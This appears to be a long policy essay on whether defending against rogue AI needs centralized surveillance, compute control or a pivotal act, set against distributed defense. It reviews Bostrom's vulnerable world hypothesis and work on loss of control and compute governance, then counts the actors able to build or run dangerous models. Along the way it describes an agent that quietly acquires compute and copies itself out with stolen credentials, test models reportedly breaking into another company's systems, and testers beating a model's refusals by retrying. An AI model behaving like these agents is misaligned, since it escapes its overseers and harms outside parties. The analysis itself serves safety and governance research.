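# Does Defending Against Rogue AI Require Centralized Surveillance and Control?

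## The question and the terms it turns on

How to defend against rogue AI is disputed in AI safety and governance. A rogue AI is one that pursues ends its developers and users did not authorize and that they cannot readily stop. Some people argue that the only reliable protection is centralized, through worldwide monitoring, control over the computing power that AI needs, or one actor strong enough to stop everyone else from building a dangerous system. Others answer that many independent defenders with good tools can keep the damage survivable, and that an authority with so much power would be the greater danger. The two sides often use the same words for different things, so the terms need to be clarified before the arguments are discussed.

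*Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting escaped AI from publicly available information, gives a hypothetical example of rogue AI. An AI agent, a model that can plan and take actions on a computer with little supervision, works inside a large AI laboratory. After a routine update to its reward signal, the agent begins to act in ways that favor its own continued operation. Over several weeks it obtains extra computing capacity through requests that look legitimate, and it uses compromised credentials to copy itself to cloud servers outside the company. By the time researchers notice the odd use of resources and try to isolate the agent, several copies are already running elsewhere.

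The laboratory's staff can see their own machines and shut them down, but they can't shut down copies running on someone else's servers. The cloud company that runs those servers can, but a copy may look to it like any other customer's program. Police can order the company to act if somebody tells them which company it is, but the next copy may be in another country. Because the people who can see the problem aren't the people who can act on it, any proposed defense has to name both and explain how a warning gets from one to the other.

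Rogue AI is no longer a far-fetched possibility. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that in July 2026, models OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face went to the police before it knew whose models they were. *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that two months later Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to 12 months.

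### Training, weights and chips

AI models are easy to copy but hard to build because of how developers make them. Developers train a modern AI model rather than writing it line by line. The model is a network of many simple computing units, and each connection between two units has a numerical strength called a weight. During training, the developer feeds the network an enormous number of examples. Whenever its output is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly so that the next output is a little better.

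According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, pre-training is the most compute-intensive stage, taking weeks or months and using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. The report also estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Developers then fine-tune the model, training it further on a smaller scale to suit it to a task or to make it refuse harmful requests.

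Training produces a set of weights, a very long list of numbers stored in a computer file. Anyone with that file, fairly ordinary software and enough chips can run the model. Running a model, called inference, means using the weights to compute an answer to a new question or instruction. A single answer takes a tiny fraction of the computing used in training, but an agent that works for days or a service with millions of users needs a lot.

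Compute is the computing power that both activities use, measured in arithmetic operations or in chips. Very few companies make up the supply chain for the most advanced chips. This makes the chips a chokepoint, an input that can be limited for everyone downstream by limiting a few suppliers. Weights are not a chokepoint. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who has chaired the international report, supports control over chips. But in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, he warns its other supporters that it is not enough if the weights are badly guarded, because using or fine-tuning an existing model is cheap and does not require the latest hardware.

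### What counts as rogue, and how it happens

A system must meet both conditions of the definition to count as rogue AI. An early version of one leading chatbot sent a user threats of blackmail and hacking. Nobody had authorized the threats, but the chatbot's owner could change it or turn it off, so it was a defective product rather than rogue AI. A hacking program that does exactly what a criminal tells it to do may be very hard for the police to stop, but this is misuse, because the program serves its user's own ends and the user can stop it.

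Other writers define rogue AI differently. In *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, Bengio calls an autonomous system "potentially rogue" if it could behave in ways catastrophically harmful to a large fraction of humanity, regardless of where its goals came from. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (2025) defines rogue AI as AI that has escaped human control and is pursuing its own goals. The international report prefers the term "loss of control" and defines it more strictly, requiring that systems be outside anyone's control and that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible.

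These differences have already caused disagreement. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor, told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, that the July agent had not gone rogue, since it was asked to do something and cheated to get there. Skeptics likewise told Ortutay that the agents were working toward goals that humans had set. Both points are fair about the final goal, but an agent can also pursue intermediate goals, and nobody at OpenAI authorized a break-in at a different company. On the definition used here, an unauthorized step of that size meets the first condition, whatever the goal behind it. Whether the developer could readily stop the system is a separate factual question.

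A rogue AI can arise because a developer loses control of its own model. The usual explanation is misalignment, a mismatch between what the developer intended and what training produced. The international report describes an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. The goal it had learned fit the training perfectly but was not the one the researchers intended. This was harmless in the experiment, but the worry is about agents that can write software, move money and copy files.

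An AI system can go rogue while still running inside the company that developed it. The pilot exercise behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk of "rogue deployment" from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, distinguishes four activities that headlines conflate: breaking into other people's systems, breaking out of containment, full escape, and infiltration as an insider. According to Sourbut, break-ins and breakouts had happened by October 2026, while full escape and insider infiltration remained hypothetical.

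Theft is another route. A dishonest employee, a foreign intelligence service or an AI agent could copy the weights and pass them on. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) explains that this is worse than misuse of a company's service because the copy is entirely outside the developer's control, and whoever holds it can train the safeguards out. Theft alone does not make a model rogue, but it means the developer, who could most easily have switched the model off, no longer can. A thief who then sets the model to act unsupervised may be unable to switch it off either.

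The remaining route is deliberate release, which covers two different acts. In the first, a company publishes a model's weights for good reasons, such as research or commerce, so that anyone can download, run and modify it. Nobody can recall such an open-weight model, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the spread of its risks across borders as irreversible and its safeguards as relatively easy to remove. In the second, a person launches a system with a destructive goal. Bengio's essay on how rogue AIs arise treats this as the simplest scenario, because once a recipe for a dangerous AI is known and accessible, one or a few people with genocidal intent are enough. This case fits the definition of a rogue AI a little less well, since the launcher chose the goal, but the system still counts when it pursues ends that the model's developers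 never authorized and nobody, including the launcher, can call it back.

### Three standards of success

A defense against rogue AI can "work" in three senses. On the strictest standard, no rogue AI is ever built. On a looser one, a rogue AI may exist but can never act freely, because it cannot get the servers, accounts, money or access it would need. On the loosest, some rogue systems act and do damage, but none causes irreversible harm. Even this standard is impossible to meet if taken literally, since every death is irreversible. Its supporters usually mean harm from which a society could not recover.

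Definitions of loss of control vary in a similar way. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the evaluation company Apollo Research, collected existing definitions and found that they disagree on, among other things, whether control can ever be regained. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI leaves that open, while several other documents describe a state with no clear way to regain control. Stix and colleagues also rated 12 scenarios from the literature by how severe the harm is and how hard it is to interrupt, and sorted the results into three degrees. A "deviation" causes some harm and is relatively easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is difficult, but possible, to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and maximally severe, as with human extinction. Someone who holds the strictest standard wants to prevent all three degrees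 at the source, while someone who holds the loosest can accept deviations, and perhaps a bounded event, as long as strict loss of control never happens.

The looser standards are based on the idea that control has levels. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausible goals and reliably achieve them, and stresses that it always depends on who is in control and at what level. For example, a company can lose control of its model while the country keeps control of its food supply.

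Much of the disagreement over surveillance comes from people who assume different standards of success without saying so. Suppose one expert tells a parliamentary committee that inspectors must be able to enter every data center on Earth, and another replies that this is needless and oppressive. They could agree on every fact about AI and still give opposite advice, because the first may define success as no rogue AI ever being built and the second as society recovering. The first standard requires total coverage, since a single missed data center is a complete failure rather than the setback it would be under the second.

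They may also have a factual disagreement about how much harm one rogue system could do before anyone reacted. If it could do irreparable harm very quickly, the loosest standard demands nearly as much as the strictest. The philosopher Nick Bostrom considers this kind of case in his vulnerable world hypothesis, the idea that some attainable technology would devastate civilization by default unless policing and global governance became far stronger.

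The choice of standard also determines which kinds of defense can meet it. Prevention means stopping anyone from building, stealing or releasing a dangerous system. Detection and response means noticing a dangerous system once it acts, then containing it and repairing the damage. Detection and response can meet only a standard that allows some failures, so the strictest standard requires relying on prevention alone.

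### Four questions inside the word "centralized"

"Centralized" is just as ambiguous. Chin and colleagues break the working part of control into a loop of sensing what is happening, deciding what to do, and intervening. Applied to defense against rogue AI, the loop raises four questions: who is watched and who watches (both part of sensing), who decides, and who can use force. A defense can be highly centralized in one of these respects and widely distributed in another.

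Air traffic control is a familiar example. A single center watches everyone flying in a given block of controlled airspace and gives them instructions. But a pilot may depart from an instruction in an emergency, and the controller cannot force an aircraft down. That power belongs to governments and their air forces. No single office controls all airspace, either. Each state is responsible for its own, and one center hands a flight over to the next.

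Vaccination looks almost like the reverse. The protection is in millions of separate bodies and works without central direction. Laboratories in many countries carry out the surveillance, mainly of the disease itself. Yet a few manufacturers make each vaccine, a national regulator decides whether to license it, and the World Health Organization recommends twice a year which strains the influenza vaccine should contain. Most countries use little force, though a government may require vaccination for school attendance.

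The same mixture appears in what people want for AI. Bengio would like high-end chips to run only code approved by a mutually chosen authority, which would centralize the decision about what may run. Bengio also wants no single person, corporation or government to be able to abuse advanced AI, and would include representatives of many interests in the governance of the companies that build it. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, uses "centralizing" in another sense, for work that makes the AI companies themselves more powerful, and contrasts it with work that strengthens institutions and defenses across the rest of society. The word therefore does not always refer to a world government.

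Centralized control, in the narrower sense that matters for a proposed defense, means that one body, or a few acting together, decides who may build or run powerful AI and can enforce the decision. It therefore depends on the questions about deciding and force. Surveillance concerns the other two questions and can exist without central control, as when thousands of separate companies each watch their own customers.

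### The remedies on offer

Three centralized remedies recur in the debate. Monitoring means that an authority watches the people, laboratories or data centers that could produce a rogue AI, so that it can step in before they do. Compute control means that governments, or the few firms in the chip supply chain, limit who can obtain or use the chips needed to train and run powerful models. A pivotal act is a single action that stops anyone else from building a world-destroying AI. Its proponents usually imagine carrying it out with powerful AI.

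The alternative is distributed defense, in which many independent people, firms and states run their own protections and no single body is in charge. These protections include better-secured software, stronger critical infrastructure and tools that detect attacks early.

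## The argument that only global control can stop every rogue AI

The best-known argument for worldwide control is about dangerous inventions in general, and AI plays only a small part in it. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from a giant urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some gray, meaning mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. People cannot put balls back, and Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided a black one more through luck than careful policy.

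To show what a black ball might look like, Bostrom imagines a different history of the atomic bomb. After the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, it turned out that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom imagines that anyone could instead set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass. Governments could ban physics research, but the expelled students would wonder why, and some would work it out. Governments could confiscate glass and batteries, but people would hide some. Sooner or later somebody would destroy a city out of hatred, for ransom or just to see what happened. In what he calls the optimistic version, people abandon the cities and live with informers and police raids.

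Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technological development continues, humanity will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless it leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition." That condition has three features. States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make serious crimes virtually impossible. The world has no reliable way to solve coordination problems between states when their vital interests are at stake. And people's motives vary widely, so that many act from self-interest and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual," would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them.

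He defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. As a share of population, 15 percent is more than double the combined death toll of both world wars and the Spanish flu. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

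### Four ways for a world to be vulnerable

The bomb made of glass and metal illustrates what Bostrom calls a Type-1 vulnerability, where mass destruction becomes so easy that the apocalyptic residual will almost certainly cause it. The more destructive a technology is, the harder it can be to use and still create this vulnerability. If a team of five needed a year to make one small nuclear device, most cities would probably survive, but civilization probably would not if the same team could make a pathogen that kills billions in that time.

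In a Type-2a vulnerability, a few powerful actors, usually states, have an incentive to do something devastating. The Cold War would have been an example if either side could have destroyed all of the other's missiles and submarines in a surprise attack. In a Type-2b vulnerability, a great many people each have an incentive to do slight damage that adds up to a catastrophe, as in a much worse version of global warming.

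The last type, Type-0, is an accident caused by a technology's hidden danger. The people in charge would go ahead with the technology even if they were cooperating perfectly, because they wrongly believe that the benefits outweigh the risks. Smaller mistakes of this kind have happened. In 1954 American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test to yield about 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had assumed that one of the two forms of lithium in the bomb would not contribute.

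### Why policing and global governance remain

Bostrom then considers possible remedies. Giving up technology altogether would require nearly halting invention everywhere, and he regards the resulting permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe in itself. He does favor holding back particular dangerous lines of work, such as laser enrichment of uranium, and speeding up protective ones. This gives people more time, but it cannot solve the problem if destruction remains easier than protection.

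Changing people's motives fails because it would remove too little of the risk. Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual might reduce the risk from easily made weapons by only 5 or 10 percent. Nobody knows in advance whether a new weapon would let one person kill a million people, a hundred million or everyone, so devastation might take one attacker or many thousands. Halving the number of attackers helps only if the number required lies between the new total and the old one. If the required number could lie anywhere across three to six powers of ten, halving covers about 0.3 of one power, which is 5 to 10 percent of the range.

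Restricting materials works well for rare ones, such as enriched uranium, but fails for those that are already everywhere, such as glass. Secrecy fails because other people rediscover the idea. Threats of punishment do not deter people who accept their own destruction. If one laboratory becomes more cautious, a less cautious one can still go ahead.

The two remaining remedies are extremely effective preventive policing, which intercepts people before they carry out a forbidden act, and global governance strong enough to make states cooperate even when they have strong reasons to refuse. Policing alone cannot stop a state that wants to strike first, and a treaty cannot stop a lone attacker whom no state is watching. Bostrom thinks both remedies are necessary when a single use of a weapon could kill billions, because one country that declines to monitor its citizens endangers everyone. He compares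 such a country, however well run in other respects, to a failed state that shelters pirates.

The argument for policing depends heavily on the size of the apocalyptic residual. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to it, or more than 8,000 people today. He gives no data for this figure.

### The High-tech Panopticon and its price

Bostrom illustrates what the policing might involve with a system he calls the "High-tech Panopticon." Everyone wears a device around the neck with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions, which Bostrom gives the deliberately Orwellian name "freedom tag." AI analyzes the video and sound in real time and sends anything suspicious to a "freedom officer" in a monitoring station, who can question the wearer or send a drone or the police. Software blurs intimate body parts, and both AI and human overseers watch the officers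 for abuse.

Bostrom writes that if the cost of this system fell to around US$140 per person per year, monitoring the whole world would take less than 1 percent of world output. The well-known $140 figure is a condition in his calculation, not an estimate of what the system would cost. With current figures, the share is still a little under 1 percent, since $140 each for roughly 8.3 billion people comes to about $1.16 trillion a year and world output is roughly $120 trillion at market exchange rates.

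Whether $140 would be enough would depend greatly on how much footage the system kept, since a modest video stream of one megabit per second adds up to about four terabytes per person per year. It would also depend on how many officers were needed to handle false alarms. Bostrom suggests the system might even save money by nearly eliminating many ordinary crimes.

He does not recommend building it. The paper "offers no judgment about the overall balance" of the arguments, and he lists serious costs, including help for despots and a world government that one bad ideology could permanently capture. He claims only that the hypothesis adds a reason for surveillance and global governance, and that the strength of this reason is roughly in proportion to the hypothesis's probability.

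He says that a reliable system would take many years to build, while a dangerous discovery might leave only hours or days to respond. He therefore considers building the system in advance and leaving it mostly unused, which he admits would be "turnkey totalitarianism."

Readers have disagreed about how much of Bostrom's paper is advocacy. Several commenters on *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that it treats his analysis as a recommendation. The post's author pointed to the paper's policy summary, which says that a general capacity to deal with easily made weapons would need "ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance." Both readings have some basis, because the summary is blunter than the body of the paper.

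### Rogue AI without anyone who wants destruction

Bostrom discusses the danger of building AI itself mainly in a footnote. In a race to develop superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, the leading developer might have to choose between launching its system before it is safe and losing its lead to someone more reckless. He classifies this as a Type-2a vulnerability, in which a few powerful actors face bad incentives. The natural remedy would be an agreement among those actors, and making eight billion people wear surveillance tags would contribute little to it.

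Rogue AI can also fit Bostrom's other types of vulnerability. Someone who deliberately releases a destructive system is much like the person with the glass and the battery. Thousands of companies that each run a slightly unsafe agent could together do great harm. A developer could also honestly misjudge whether a system is safe, which would be an accident in Bostrom's sense if everyone else would have made the same mistake. He notes that this type needs no ill-intentioned actors. Central control does not help much against such accidents, because a world authority that shared the mistake would approve the system.

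The Panopticon is also poorly suited to stopping rogue AI because it watches people. It could catch a person typing the command that launches a rogue system, but not a program copying itself from one server to another while nobody was at a keyboard. Military planning has a similar gap, according to *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025), because it is designed for human adversaries rather than a self-directed AI.

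Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, makes an argument specific to AI. An AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is an AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as a person. Suppose careful people build well-behaved AGIs. Could those protect everyone from badly behaved ones? An AI-generated abstract of the post gives four reasons why they might fail:

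- Attack may be easier than defense. A rogue AI needs to find one weakness, and the defenders have to fix them all.
- People may not trust a good AGI enough to let it act. A hospital or an army could reasonably refuse to give an AI control of its systems, even an AI that offers to protect them.
- Good AGIs may lack the resources for the job, since they have only the chips, money and access that people allow them.
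- Some bad AGIs may be dangerous enough that the only adequate defense is to prevent anyone from building them. A good AGI would then have to interfere with other people's projects in advance.

In a comment under another of Byrnes's essays, Max Ra posted a passage that adds to the resource problem. Out-of-control AGIs could steal what they need, manipulate people with lies, and cause wars, pandemics or blackouts. They could also act without first getting many different people to agree. A good AGI that respected the law would have none of these advantages.

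According to the abstract, Byrnes doubts that better cybersecurity, global coordination or a more resilient society would be enough. That leaves extreme measures. People could forcibly prevent anyone from building an AGI, rely on friendly AGIs that no longer let humans correct them, or build a massive defense system after an AGI has already caused a catastrophe. He considers none of these likely. This is awkward for supporters of a world authority, since Byrnes shares their pessimism about defense but also doubts the global coordination they rely on.

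*If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, a 2024 forum post, raises a similar worry about AIs that obey their owners. It assumes that developers learn to build AGIs that follow orders, and that these AGIs spread to many owners. The owners would then face a one-off prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by betraying the others whatever they do. Whoever attacked first would probably win, by hiding and letting an AGI improve its own intelligence and weapons. According to the post, this outcome is not inevitable. The scenario involves misuse rather than rogue AI, but it shows that making every AI obedient would not settle the debate.

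### The argument in four premises

Bostrom's and Byrnes's arguments can combine into one argument about rogue AI:

1. One rogue system is enough to devastate civilization.
2. Defense cannot hold after release. Once such a system is acting freely, nobody can contain it in time.
3. Many actors can make such a system, whether or not they intend to.
4. Only universal control reaches all of those actors.

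The conclusion is that avoiding devastation requires universal control. This depends on an unstated assumption that at least one of the many actors who could make a rogue AI eventually will. Bostrom's version justifies the assumption with the "apocalyptic residual", the people who would cause mass destruction even at great harm to themselves. The AI version can justify it by pointing out that someone could make a rogue AI by accident. The conclusion does not imply that universal control would work or be worthwhile.

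The premise that one system is enough would be false if a rogue AI could do only limited harm before people reacted, for example because it could not get enough chips or its plans needed slow work in laboratories and factories. The models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did not devastate anything, which shows that society can survive some failures, but this is weak evidence about what a much more capable system could do.

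The argument could also work without this premise, since Bostrom allows that many moderate disasters could add up to a devastating one. But defenders could then learn from the early disasters, so the argument would depend more on whether defense can succeed.

*Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict* explains that the pessimism about defense would be wrong if building defenses were at least as easy as attacking, because nobody would then need to strike first. But the post adds that a superintelligence would choose its weapon, so if tiny machines turned out to be easy to defend against, it would use something else. The defense therefore has to hold against every kind of attack the AI could choose.

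*AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* describes attackers' usual advantage as a "many-to-one" problem, because defenders must secure many weak points and attackers need to succeed only once. It expresses hope that well-behaved AI could reverse this by finding and fixing weaknesses faster than attackers can use them, which would reduce the need for global measures such as a pause in development. The programmer Vitalik Buterin also aims to remove attackers' advantage, by speeding up defensive technology.

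How dangerous a technology is depends on what surrounds it. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, gives the example of fire, which is much easier to live with where there are fire-resistant materials, fire engines and building codes. He also proposes an opposite to Bostrom's hypothesis, the "Friendly World Hypothesis," which holds that humanity is extremely unlikely to gain capabilities that make its destruction nearly inevitable, even without stronger policing. Nielsen treats the two as ends of a continuum and thinks people often choose between them by instinct, based on their own expertise.

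The premise about many actors would be false if only a few organizations could ever build or obtain a dangerous system, and the defense would then have to cover only a handful of companies and states. For the number to stay that small, the necessary computing power would have to stay expensive and the weights of dangerous models would have to stay secret. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives a reason to doubt that the number will stay small, since the ability to develop AI spreads quickly to smaller actors whose work is hard for a state to monitor.

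The last premise, that only universal control reaches everyone, could fail in two opposite ways. The first is that something less intrusive might be enough. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes building mechanisms into AI chips that check whether their owners keep to agreed rules. The paper suggests that this could cover all or nearly all of the relevant computing in data centers, and that it could work through verification alone, without anyone directly blocking violations. This would still be a global system, and the paper acknowledges its significant potential for abuse and suggests requiring several major states to approve every rule. But the system would monitor chips, so people would not need to wear freedom tags.

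The other possibility is that no form of control reaches everyone. The private governance framework says that nobody designing rules for frontier AI should seek or expect absolute control over all AI development. If no control reaches everyone, the premise is false and the strictest standard of success cannot be met.

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), in which Stix and colleagues set out their three degrees of loss of control, starts from similar pessimism but proposes a different remedy. It describes a "state of vulnerability," in which an AI system has, or could get, enough capability and access to cause loss of control once something triggers it. Stix and colleagues think society is unlikely to avoid this state because of economic and strategic pressure, and that judging in advance whether a system is too dangerous to deploy will be hard or impossible. They propose many layers of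 safeguards and oversight to prevent any trigger from causing loss of control. Someone could therefore share most of their pessimism without concluding that the world needs a single controller. However, the layers would have to keep working for as long as the system was in use, which is also demanding.

### Do the objections to Bostrom apply to AI?

The economist Robin Hanson responded to an early version of Bostrom's paper in a 2018 blog post, *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He was skeptical that technology is making small groups more dangerous, and said he had not seen anyone show data of such a trend for guns, bombs, germs, computer hacking or anything similar. He later added two supporting quotations to the post. The writer Kevin Kelly said in 2012 that a person working alone cannot kill more people than someone could 200 or 2,000 years ago. The researcher Anders Sandberg compared weapons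 on an index of lethality and found that an AK-47 and a nuclear bomb are about equally lethal per dollar, and that the heavier weapons need large support teams.

This objection is strong against the idea of one person with a doomsday weapon, but much weaker against rogue AI. The data cover what people can do with tools, while a rogue AI may act without anyone directing it. A capable AI agent might also do the work of the large support team. A reader of Hanson's post pointed out that thieves do not pay what it cost to build a weapon, which applies especially well to AI models because they are far cheaper to copy than to train. Still, Hanson's demand for a trend is reasonable. For AI, the relevant trend would be in how far systems can act, spread and resist shutdown on their own, which people can measure.

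Hanson also warned that "bad cases make bad law," meaning that policy based on extreme, unlikely scenarios tends to go wrong, partly because equally extreme scenarios can be used to argue for less governance. He added that existing institutions respond especially badly to such scenarios, citing past policy on extreme nanotechnology scenarios as an example. These points apply fully to AI, though they would be weaker if rogue AI turned out not to be unlikely.

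*Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* argues that surveillance is neither necessary nor sufficient even against an easily made plague. Vaccines or masks could also work if they were cheap enough. The paper gives the example of a vaccine at $1 a dose against a virus that costs $5 per infection. A state with total surveillance might also choose not to stop the plague.

One commenter replied that a Type-1 vulnerability, by definition, devastates civilization by default, so ordinary protection must already have failed. The author answered that this makes it true by definition that surveillance is needed. Another commenter said that inventing an antidote is not enough, because people must also make it and distribute it everywhere, while the weapon may need to be used only once.

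Whether defense can hold against a freely acting rogue AI is an empirical question that nobody can settle by definition, and the author is right that a conclusion about surveillance should wait for the answer. The reply about distribution also matters, because software defenses spread quickly to computers that install updates and slowly to those that don't.

In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, a comment on Bostrom's paper, Ćirković argues that people join the apocalyptic residual because of what happens to them, so its membership is not fixed. He names the effect after an astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who suffers in China's Cultural Revolution and later invites aliens to invade Earth. Ćirković proposes that totalitarianism radicalizes a significant part of the residual, so surveillance that drifts toward totalitarianism could create more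 of the people it was meant to stop. He supports this with the novel and scholarship on totalitarian movements, but gives no data on how many attackers became radicalized this way.

This objection mostly does not apply to the AI version of the argument. Having fewer angry people could reduce the risk that someone deliberately launches a destructive AI, but it would not make developers less likely to lose control of a model by accident.

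Ćirković's other proposal applies better to AI. He objects that Bostrom treats invention as random and then tries to control its results. He suggests mapping possible technologies in advance so that people can recognize black balls and avoid inventing them. But many AI developers already suspect that AI might be a black ball and are building it anyway. A map could still show them which kinds of system are most dangerous, but it would not remove their reasons to compete.

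One objection from the Effective Altruism Forum post is stronger for AI than for any other technology. The Panopticon needs an AI that sees and hears nearly everything people do and can call out armed officers. The post claims that AI safety researchers all agree such a system would be a disaster. When a commenter challenged this, the author conceded that no survey supported it, but the concern does not depend on a survey. If the monitoring AI went rogue, or a rogue AI took it over, it would already have cameras on everyone and a police force used to following its alerts.

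## Counting the actors a defense must cover

The case for universal control depends on there being many actors who could each set off a disaster. For AI, people can estimate that number instead of assuming it. An actor here is any state, company, group or person able to start a dangerous system, whatever their intent. Counting them means listing the ways to get such a system running, working out the money, skill and access each requires, and identifying who has all three today. The count needs updating every year because these requirements are falling.

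### Four routes and what they cost

Training a model from scratch is the most expensive route, and few can afford the hundreds of millions of dollars that the international report gives for a leading system. *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard (Lambert, 2026), includes a timeline of the key open-weight models, and eight developers account for the releases up to August 2026: Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba, MiniMax, Moonshot, Z.ai and OpenAI. Amazon, which released its Ergo model in December, and the makers of Claude, Gemini and Grok bring the total to twelve. This count is a minimum because it leaves out any secret state program.

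Modifying an open-weight model costs far less than training one from scratch, because someone else has already paid for the pre-training. The developer's safeguards add little difficulty. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that when DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused hacking tasks, testers got past the refusal by trying again a few times. Nobody has a good count of the people with the skill to modify these models, but Hugging Face hosts well over a million models, and a great many are altered versions of someone else's release.

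Stealing weights takes rare skill or a willing insider, so the number of capable thieves is probably much smaller. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, name competitors, nation-states and major terrorist groups as candidates. A thief could take a model before its release, or one that the developer had decided never to release. If the thief then posts the weights online, the small number of thieves no longer limits how many people can get the model.

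Running a copy is the cheapest route. AISI priced one attempt at a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which it thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. The attempt cost roughly $85 with Anthropic's closed Opus models, $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The cheaper attempts did not fully succeed, and GLM-5.2 typically stalled about a third of the way through. But in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, a report from the research group Epoch AI, Lee (2026) found that the newer GLM-5.3 could build working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. People told the models what to attack in these tests, so the results are evidence about misuse, but an agent that someone leaves running unsupervised costs the same.

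The price of running a model of fixed quality has also dropped quickly. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) cites a fall of more than 280-fold between late 2022 and late 2024 for models as good as GPT-3.5, which powered the original ChatGPT. That is about 17-fold a year.

Hardware is less of an obstacle than the size of these models suggests. Moonshot's Kimi K3, by far the largest open-weight model when it was announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights (scaling01, 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*). At half a byte per weight, a common level of compression, it takes up 1.4 terabytes. That just fits on one server with eight data center chips of 192 gigabytes each, or about 1.5 terabytes in total. Few people own such a server, but cloud companies rent them by the hour. Smaller models need much less. An August 2025 finding in Epoch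 AI's *Open-weight models* is that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the frontier's performance within a year or less.

A huge number of actors can run one copy of a dangerous model, but few can yet run a hundred thousand copies on their own chips, because AI compute is concentrated. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China.

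### How fast training gets cheaper

Developers keep finding ways to train an equally good model with less computing. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast. They put 179 models on a single capability scale, using scores from 38 standard tests, and related capability to training with the equation

C = k log F + b

where C is a model's capability, F is the number of arithmetic operations in its training, k is how much capability extra computing buys, and b is the quality of the algorithms. Three generations of Meta's Llama models, each trained at several sizes, gave an average k of 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by about 0.297 a year. If b rises by that much and C stays the same, log F must fall by 0.297 ÷ 0.168, or about 1.77. That corresponds to dividing F by e^1.77, which is roughly 6.

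At that rate, a capability that costs $1 billion to train today costs about $167 million after one year, $28 million after two, $4.6 million after three and $0.8 million after four. Cheaper chips reduce the cost further. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that computing per dollar grows about 1.3-fold a year, which would cut the four-year cost to about $270,000.

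The sixfold rate is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues' estimates range from no improvement to 50-fold a year, depending on which Llama generation supplies k. For the most efficient models instead of the most capable ones, their central estimate is ninefold, with a range from threefold to 40-fold. They are suspicious of the highest figures, which come from Llama 3.1, but can't explain them. They also assume that efficiency improves equally fast for small and large training runs, which they didn't have the data to test.

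Estimates from other methods vary about as widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds progress of about threefold a year, based on the falling prices companies charge to run open models, after subtracting the effect of cheaper hardware. At the other end, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the least computing any model has needed to reach a level others had already reached.

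| Yearly gain in efficiency | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | After 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold (*The Price of Progress*) | $333 million | $111 million | $37 million | $12 million |
| 6-fold (Ho and colleagues) | $167 million | $28 million | $4.6 million | $0.8 million |
| 60-fold (MIRI) | $17 million | $280,000 | $4,600 | $77 |

The last row gives an absurd result, which is a reason not to extrapolate a 60-fold rate over four years. The rate is so high partly because a follower looks very efficient when the model it matches used computing wastefully. In Epoch AI's data, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored about as well as Grok 4 half a year later, with roughly 1/86 of the training computing. GPT-5, which scored slightly higher, used only about 11 times as much as Kimi K2.5. Both ratios rest on speculative estimates for the closed models. A follower can also train on a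 leader's answers, which is called distillation, and its own training total then leaves out some of the computing its results depended on.

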